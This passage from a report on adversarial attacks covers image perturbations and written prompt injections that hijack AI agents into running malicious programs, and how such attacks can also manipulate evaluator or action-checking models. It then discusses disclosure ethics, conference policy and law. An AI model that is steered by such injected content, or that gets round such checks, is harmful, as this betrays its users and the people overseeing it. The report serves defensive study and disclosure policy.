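Adding a second model to evaluate the agent's work helped only if the attacker did not also manipulate the evaluator. The captioner attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator saw clean captions, but rose to 36% when it saw the attacker's captions, because it then approved more bad actions and rejected some good ones. Telling the main model to ignore suspicious instructions made no difference. Having GPT-4o caption every image and replace any text that disagreed with its caption reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. But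 the transferred images had already corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so an attacker could target that check instead.

### Agents that operate a computer

Some agents control a whole computer. They take a screenshot, decide what to do, and move the mouse or type. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents of this kind that used open models from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision series, in a Windows test environment. They placed the altered image in the desktop background or in a post on the social network Bluesky, where it took up about a seventh of the screen.

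The attack has to still work after several processing steps between the screen and the model. A separate program, the screen parser, finds buttons and text and draws numbered boxes around them. Its output can't be differentiated, so the researchers ran it first and calculated the gradient on the screenshot with the boxes already in place. They chose an area that no box overlapped, and checked regularly that the altered image hadn't caused new boxes to appear. They also had to account for the agent shrinking the screenshot, and to round every pixel value to a whole number so that an ordinary image file could store it.

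Each image carried a complete malicious program for the agent to write out and run. One program (33 tokens) filled up the computer's memory, and the other (52 tokens) opened a pornographic website. The researchers picked these as demonstrations, and an attacker could choose other actions available to the agent.

Images made for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. The researchers then made new images using 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, and tested them on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. They did this with the model's temperature set to 0, where it always chooses the most likely token, and to 1, where it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

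| Location and action | New requests and screens, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 | New screen parser as well, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, fill memory | 100% | 89% | 59% | 36% |
| Desktop, open website | 100% | 90% | 40% | 24% |
| Social media, fill memory | 100% | 75% | 62% | 29% |
| Social media, open website | 100% | 84% | 98% | 71% |

The formula for P(y) shows why temperature matters and why long commands require very precise control of the model. The researchers stopped optimising once every token had a probability above 99%. At exactly 99%, the model would always write the program correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the probability of getting all 33 tokens right would be 0.99³³, or 72%, and the probability of getting all 52 right would be 59%. If an unfamiliar request lowered each token's probability to 90%, the model's chance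 of writing the 33-token program correctly at temperature 1 would fall to about 3%.

The researchers also had the agent open a browser, find the social network and summarise its latest posts, then showed it the altered post partway through. On unfamiliar screens, the attack succeeded 67% of the time for the memory program and 42% for the website at temperature 0. This test was fairer than starting with the image already on screen. But the researchers inserted the post into the screenshots themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would come across such a post.

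Aichberger and colleagues suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the image, spreading the attack from one agent to another like a computer worm, but they left testing this to future work. They advise people to avoid such agents until developers fix these weaknesses, or to run them only on virtual machines without sensitive data.

### Whether an image works on other models

In all three studies, the attacks with the highest success rates used a model's weights. That is a plausible scenario because many companies build products on open models, but an attacker hijacking agents built on closed models has to rely on transfer. Images that Bailey and colleagues made for LLaVA never produced the chosen sentence on BLIP-2, nor did images made for BLIP-2 produce it on LLaVA. An image optimised for two models at once succeeded 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on BLIP-2.

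Aichberger and colleagues had a similar result with closely related models. They made one image for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked on each at least 92% of the time, but it did not work well on a fourth version from the same series.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models. They looked for images that would make a model give useful answers to harmful requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score the answers. Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but no image made for a single model worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Images made for eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

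The researchers found some transfer between nearly identical models. When two models shared starting weights but one had received extra training data, the image raised the second model's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. Further training on the same data gradually weakened the attack. A company that trains an open model further before using it may therefore gain some protection, though not enough to rely on. With eight models very similar to the target, the researchers usually achieved almost full transfer, but an outsider would rarely have eight near copies of a closed product.

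The need for exact wording can't fully explain these failures. Bailey and colleagues needed a particular sentence, but Schaeffer and colleagues accepted any harmful and useful answer. The kind of change the attacker seeks may matter more. Wu and colleagues altered what images seemed to show, and the altered images had some effect on GPT-4o when transferred to it. Bailey and colleagues also distinguish between changing what a model perceives and hiding instructions in an image, and they cite earlier work in which altered perceptions transferred. So an attacker may find it easier to make an unfamiliar agent mistake one product for another than to make it run a program.

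Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable jailbreak images, but they don't claim that such images are impossible. All four studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates can't be applied to agents in use in 2026. GPT-4o was harder to fool than GPT-4V, and newer models may be harder still, but an attack's failure to transfer between old models is little evidence that a better attack would fail on new ones.

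### Written instructions

An attacker can also hide a plain written instruction in a web page or email for an agent to read. This is called prompt injection, and the hidden text is an adversarial example in the broad sense. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's gradients or weights. Developers train their models to follow written instructions, so the same sentence may work on models from several companies.

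In Wu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, written text achieved 40%, compared with at most 31% for the image attacks. Text also did better in Bailey and colleagues' fourth experiment, where a written instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome worked on all 20 test questions. An image with no limit on its changes achieved 85%, and one limited to changes of 8/255 achieved only 5%.

Bailey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that images are the stronger method, based on a comparison with computer-optimised text. That text produced the chosen sentence 13.5% of the time and never produced the email command. But it was a string of nonsense, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a clearly written request would have worked.

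Researchers have also demonstrated written attacks on real products. Bailey and colleagues cite successful prompt injections against real applications, some of them hidden in material that a model was likely to retrieve. Aichberger and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Johann Rehberger, in which an injected prompt put a computer operated by Anthropic's Claude under an outsider's control. The hijacking images in the three agent studies were used only on research models and in test environments. For anyone who wants to take over an agent built on a closed model, a written injection is therefore easier than calculating a perturbation, just as blurring logos was easier for phishers.

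Images do have advantages for an attacker. A person looking at the page sees an ordinary photograph, and a seller caught with a perturbed one can claim not to have known. Aichberger and colleagues add that filters are getting better at blocking malicious text, which would make images more attractive to attackers. They may be overestimating the filters, since *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks broke twelve safeguards for language models.

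A defence that checks actions could help against both methods. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate model that reads only the user's request and the agent's next action, not the screen. If the user asked for a summary of some posts and the agent is about to open a terminal, the checker can block the action. It would do less against an attack that makes the agent choose the wrong product, because the user did ask the agent to buy something. The attacker may also have written the proposed action, and could try to use it to give the checker instructions.

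## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing attacks on malware filters and AI agents can help criminals, but it can also help developers fix those systems. Which effect is larger depends on who learns something new and what they can do with it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford proposed a way to compare the two effects. They don't analyse adversarial examples, so the applications of their framework to car cameras and malware filters below are this report's own.

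### A framework for weighing publication

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research will increase or reduce the harm done by people who deliberately misuse it. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so research might still be worth publishing even if doing so increases that harm.

Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers anyway. Researchers sometimes also argue that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it to excuse its own decision to publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

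Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps experts who had not quite thought of it, while code mostly helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own from the paper.

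Knowledge of a defence can help attackers too. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" describes Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, and a detector for them. When the detector filtered Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

A warning helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, have people to work on a fix, can find one, and can get it to everyone affected. A company can repair its website once for all its users, but when a lock has a flaw, every owner may have to buy a new one. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

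Whether publication helps defenders depends heavily on how much it speeds up the fix. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five criminal groups know about a flaw, and that the vendor would take 300 days to find and repair it without help. Counting one attacker-day for each day a group has access, that is 1,500 attacker-days. If researchers publish the flaw, 50 groups can use it, but the vendor repairs it in 10 days, which reduces the total to 500.

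| What happens | Groups able to attack | Days until the fix | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Researchers publish without warning the vendor | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Researchers tell the vendor and publish after the fix | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Researchers publish, but there is no fix in the first 300 days | 50 | 300 | 15,000 |

Let n be the number of groups with the knowledge if nobody publishes and N the number if someone does. If publication shortens the time to a fix from T days to t, publishing without warning reduces the total only if

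N · t < n · T

In the example, publication multiplies the attackers by ten, so the fix has to arrive more than ten times as fast for total damage to fall. If publication doesn't speed up the fix, it can't reduce the total, though it may still help customers who hear about the flaw and stop relying on the product. The calculation assumes that all groups do equal damage and that the fix is complete, which is rarely true of fixes for adversarial examples.

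Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice. This applies less to adversarial examples, because they exploit programs, and digital systems are generally the easiest to patch. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and years of broken defences suggest that the weakness behind adversarial examples may be.

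### Two cases: car stickers and a malware filter

Stickers can make a car's camera miss a stop sign. The general method has been public since 2017, so an attacker would learn little from another paper about it. Attackers still lack patterns that work on a particular car. These are hard to find, as Wang and colleagues showed when 28 of their 30 tests on recent cars failed. A printable file for a named car model would therefore be the most dangerous thing to publish, because anyone with a colour printer could use it. Few people seem to want to attack cars this way, since knocking the sign over is easier.

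A carmaker has its model's weights, so its engineers can run stronger attacks than an outsider can. They probably know that stickers on road signs can fool cameras, but may not know that their own product fails. They could retrain the model or have the car check signs against a map. The change would have to reach cars already on the road, some of which may have hardware too old for a better model. Drivers can protect themselves by watching for road signs themselves, but have more reason to do so if they know their car is affected.

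Many criminals want a general bypass of a malware filter, like the text that Skylight Cyber used against Cylance, and those with a copy of the product can test their attempts in private. Skylight's project took about a week, so a skilled group may well find such a bypass before any researcher does. Publishing the text would make it available to a much larger number of people who could never have found it themselves but could paste it into a file. The vendor also gains more than a carmaker would, because it can write a partial fix within days and send it to customers automatically.

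| Question | Stickers for a particular car | General bypass of a malware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | They have the method, but rarely a working pattern | Skilled groups may |
| Who could use it once it is public? | Anyone with a printer, but few have a motive | Anyone with a malicious file, and many have a motive |
| Is there a fix? | A partial one, such as retraining or map checks | A partial one, such as ignoring the text used |
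| How easily does the fix spread? | Slowly, and perhaps never to older cars | Within days, by automatic update |

These answers favour telling the filter's maker first and publishing the finding soon after the update. A long delay would mostly protect criminals who already have the bypass. Researchers can leave out the exact text, as Skylight did at first. With the stickers, waiting helps only if the carmaker is working on a fix. If it isn't, researchers can publish the test results and withhold the printable pattern while vulnerable cars remain in use.

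### What a patch means

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that patching a machine learning model is less certain than patching ordinary software. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials, organised by groups at Georgetown and Stanford. They write that a patch may require retraining the model, which can be expensive and can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and that in some cases a patch may not be feasible.

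Retraining a filter can stop one attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose a filter adds up points for everything it finds in a file and blocks any file whose total is below zero. A malicious program scores −6. Ten pieces of text from legitimate software are worth 1 point each, and another 90 are worth 0.2 points each. An attacker who discovers the first ten needs to add only six of them to bring the total to zero and get the program past the filter.

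After researchers publish this bypass, the vendor retrains the filter to ignore all ten pieces. The published bypass stops working, but an attacker can instead add 30 of the other 90 pieces, which are worth 0.2 points each, or 6 points in total. This attack needs five times as many additions, but each takes almost no effort. Ignoring the other 90 pieces as well would make the filter block more legitimate programs.

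A vendor's patch announcement may mean only that the published example no longer works. Customers also need to know whether an attacker who repeats the search on the new version will find another bypass, and how long that would take. Finding out requires an adaptive attack on the patched product. Even a temporary patch is useful if attackers need longer to find the next bypass than the vendor needs to block it.

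Musser and colleagues point out that a company that continually retrains its model on new data may soon remove a flaw without knowing it was there. Other companies adapt a central model separately for many devices, so an attack or a fix that works on one device may not work on another.

Vendors may also disagree with researchers about whether there is anything to patch. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make face recognition harder. A company could call this an attack or ordinary customer behavior. Musser and colleagues expect companies to keep more systems online despite known flaws and to concentrate on limiting the damage. For example, a bank could keep using an imperfect model and have a clerk check every large payment the model approves.

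A complete fix may never come, so a workable deadline for coordinated disclosure is the date by which the vendor could have retrained the model or added a check.

### The 2020 warning about neural networks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which had published the notice about Cylance, issued a much broader warning on 19 March 2020. Note VU#425163 covers all neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method. CERT/CC calls the problem a vulnerability in the algorithm and writes that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it. In the cases it knew of, this took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines.

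Its examples are speech recognition that transcribes whatever the attacker chooses, face recognition fooled by eyeglass frames, and stickers that caused a Tesla to steer into another lane. It adds that in January 2020 researchers demonstrated similar attacks on cars using images that could be projected from a drone.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, testing against known attacks, and protecting the model with other security measures. It warned that preprocessing the inputs or hiding the gradient doesn't work against an attacker who knows about the defense. It notified no vendors, because the note was not about a particular product, and it left the severity rating undefined.

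CERT/CC's technical description is overstated. It says that an attacker can find an adversarial example within "some arbitrary" distance of the original input. If that means any distance, however small, it is wrong. In the earlier cat photograph example, no change of less than 0.02 per pixel alters the label. CERT/CC also attributes the weakness to gradient descent, but a network with the same weights would make the same mistakes no matter how its developers had found those weights. Papernot and colleagues also fooled decision trees, which developers normally train without gradient descent.

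CERT/CC's note was easy to justify on Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. Attackers learned almost nothing from it, because the methods had been public for years, while companies that had bought AI products without knowing the risk received a warning and some advice. Brundage and colleagues had asked whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, and CERT/CC in effect said yes for neural network classifiers. But the warning was too general to help a company decide which products to deal with first. CERT/CC notes that vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use, so a customer might not know whether the warning applied to them.

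### What researchers report about disclosure

When a flaw is in a particular product, the vendor's chance to respond depends on researchers contacting the vendor. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues looked for evidence of such contact in 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology, such as chatbots and translation programs. They found the papers by searching the field's main archive for terms associated with three kinds of attack: adversarial examples, backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model) and the reconstruction of private data. The sample includes papers on defences as well as attacks.

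| What Lent and colleagues looked for | Result among 80 papers |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 papers (51%) |
| Possible misuse mentioned | 37% |
| Dual use discussed | None |
| Coordinated disclosure reported | None |
| No usable code released | 36% |

The last row includes papers whose links were broken or led to empty folders. Concern about misuse was lowest in papers on adversarial attacks and highest in those on backdoors. Some papers on defences claimed that their work carried no risk, but one acknowledged that criminals could study its defence to get around it.

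None of the papers reports disclosure to a vendor, but some researchers may have contacted one without mentioning it. Many attacked models they had trained themselves, so they had no vendor to notify. Others used BERT and RoBERTa, older models that Google and Meta had released for anyone to download. The companies could publish new versions but couldn't repair the copies already in use.

Papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't report disclosure either, and this is harder to excuse because those models have an owner who can change them. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper from outside their sample to show that disclosure is possible. In that paper, Carlini and colleagues extracted part of a commercial language model, told OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

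Lent and colleagues want researchers to notify companies 60 to 90 days before publication. For models that anyone can download, they suggest telling the developer or the website that hosts the model. They recognise that this becomes difficult in a field that values testing many models, because researchers can automate the tests but still have to correspond with each company themselves.

They also want researchers to release more code when appropriate. They argue that criminals will make time to rebuild an attack from a paper, but defenders are busy with other work. They cite the security company Rapid7, which reported in 2022 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. This figure shows that attackers can move quickly, but it doesn't show how often publication leads to attacks, because it covers only widely exploited flaws. Released code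 also saves time for less skilled attackers, who benefit most from it in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

Computer security conferences have a stronger tradition of disclosure. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading conferences of 2024. Researchers who discussed ethics focused on ethics board approval, protecting study participants, and responsible disclosure, but discussion of how the benefits compared with the harms was lacking. In interviews, 24 security researchers expressed a strong wish to act ethically but had no consistent way of deciding what that required.

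Researchers have little data for judging whether a paper will help attackers more than defenders, and disclosure procedures cover only whom to contact and how long to wait. According to Musser and colleagues, most information about flaws in AI systems comes from academic work, security companies and companies' tests of their own products. Many security teams lack the expertise to recognise an attack on a model, and organisations that do observe one rarely tell others. Musser and colleagues' workshop recommended arrangements for sharing such reports. Without such arrangements, nobody can count attacks before and after a paper appears, so whether publication helps attackers or defenders more remains a matter of judgement.

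### What conferences ask of authors

Researchers don't agree on who should make that judgement. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe a dinner that the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held in March 2019, soon after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. Guests acted as review panels for an imaginary technology company and decided whether to publish fictional breakthroughs in video generation, automatic detection of software flaws, and conversation and reading comprehension. None of the cases involved adversarial examples, although a program that finds software flaws has a similar dual use.

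In a short survey reported by Leibowicz and colleagues, 20 AI researchers fell into three significant groups. One thought openness was best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and the third preferred sharing within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific and don't give the size of each group, so the result shows only that all three views had real support. The respondents agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards rather than each organisation's own rules.

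The participants also thought that a review could probably delay a result by a few months or years but not suppress it. The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time, which is a reason to ask vendors about their plans before agreeing on a publication date.

Conferences can set common standards because researchers need their papers accepted. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, tells authors who expose a flaw in a system to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. If an application could create security vulnerabilities, authors should recommend or implement protection. They must also complete a checklist that covers their work's effects on society, but they don't have to write a separate section on those effects. NeurIPS can reject a paper or revoke its publication status for violations of the conference's ethics code.

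These rules work best when the system has an owner with a suitable procedure. They give less guidance on attacks that transfer between many models, or on companies that don't accept that their product has a flaw. NeurIPS also expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and a criminal may need the same information to carry out the attack.

For its 2026 meeting, the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, required every paper to include an appendix on ethics and could reject a paper without review if it was missing. In its preliminary call for the 2027 meeting, USENIX only strongly encourages the appendix, but reviewers still assess the ethics of each paper and can reject it on those grounds.

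In both calls, USENIX expects authors to share their code and data or explain why they can't. In 2026, one acceptable reason was to prevent misuse of an attack before defences were in place. The 2027 call accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason and mentions no time limit. That suits attacks that may never have a full defence, but it could also let researchers keep code private indefinitely. USENIX asks researchers to show reviewers any withheld material in confidence if they can. Reviewers can then check that an attack works before the conference accepts the paper, without making the code public.

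USENIX also requires papers on machine learning security to include a threat model describing the attacker, the exposed parts of the system, and how general and practical the attack is. Papers that only make a model more resistant to random noise are outside the conference's scope. These rules respond to Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that papers rarely identified a plausible attacker. The threat model also helps reviewers judge how useful a paper would be to a criminal.

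University ethics boards are poorly placed to do this work. In the United States, they exist to protect people who take part in research, not people whom a published attack might harm later. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe how researchers tested whether they could introduce vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without the developers' consent. When conference reviewers told the researchers to consult their university's board, the board decided that the study did not involve human subjects.

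### US law on testing

Researchers who test a company's product in the United States also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits taking information from a computer without authorisation or beyond the access a person has. Musser and colleagues point out that many adversarial attacks may not involve unauthorised access. For instance, a spammer who adds innocent words to an email sends it to the filter like any other email.

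Another part of the Act prohibits knowingly sending a program, information, code or command that damages a computer without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor might argue that an image that fools a classifier impairs the system's integrity. The defence could answer that the image changed nothing on the computer, and that the model will classify the next image normally. In 2023 Musser and colleagues considered it unclear whether the Act covered some of these attacks.

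Lent and colleagues write that security researchers widely accept testing software or hardware on one's own equipment without the maker's consent, even if it breaks a licence agreement, but expect explicit permission for tests on someone else's computers. A researcher could therefore take apart a purchased copy of a malware filter but would need permission to attack a company's online service. This is a professional norm, and a court might take a different view.

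Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues note that this is a guideline, not law, so some research may still be illegal even if nobody prosecutes it. A company can give stronger protection by running a disclosure programme that authorises outsiders to test its products, but only if the programme covers adversarial examples. Tesla, for example, judged Tencent's work on lane stickers ineligible for its reward scheme.

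Legal uncertainty probably favours attackers, because it may lead a cautious researcher to drop a project that would have led to a fix, while criminals already intend to break the law. The 2022 workshop nevertheless advised against amending anti-hacking laws to cover attacks on AI systems, an idea that Brundage and colleagues had raised. Musser and colleagues warn that such an amendment could easily be too broad, and add that malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws.

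The law can also put pressure on companies whose products fail. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, claims the power to act against businesses that don't take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. Musser and colleagues suggest it could also charge a company with deception for advertising a model as robust when it has foreseeable flaws. They knew of no case that had directly tested these powers on vulnerable AI systems. If the Commission brought one, published attacks could be evidence that the company should have foreseen the problem.

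### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It explicitly covers adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Where appropriate, the system must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. A provider that cannot remove the weakness may therefore be able to comply by limiting the damage.

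These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants, and the later date to AI in products other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

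Article 15 would not directly cover either of the two cases above, because cars have their own approval rules and the Act does not generally treat a malware filter as high-risk. Its requirements apply to providers, the organisations that develop a high-risk system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name. They do not apply to a researcher who publishes an attack. But providers will have a legal reason to follow attack research, because a company that ignored a well-known published attack would struggle to argue that its protection was appropriate.
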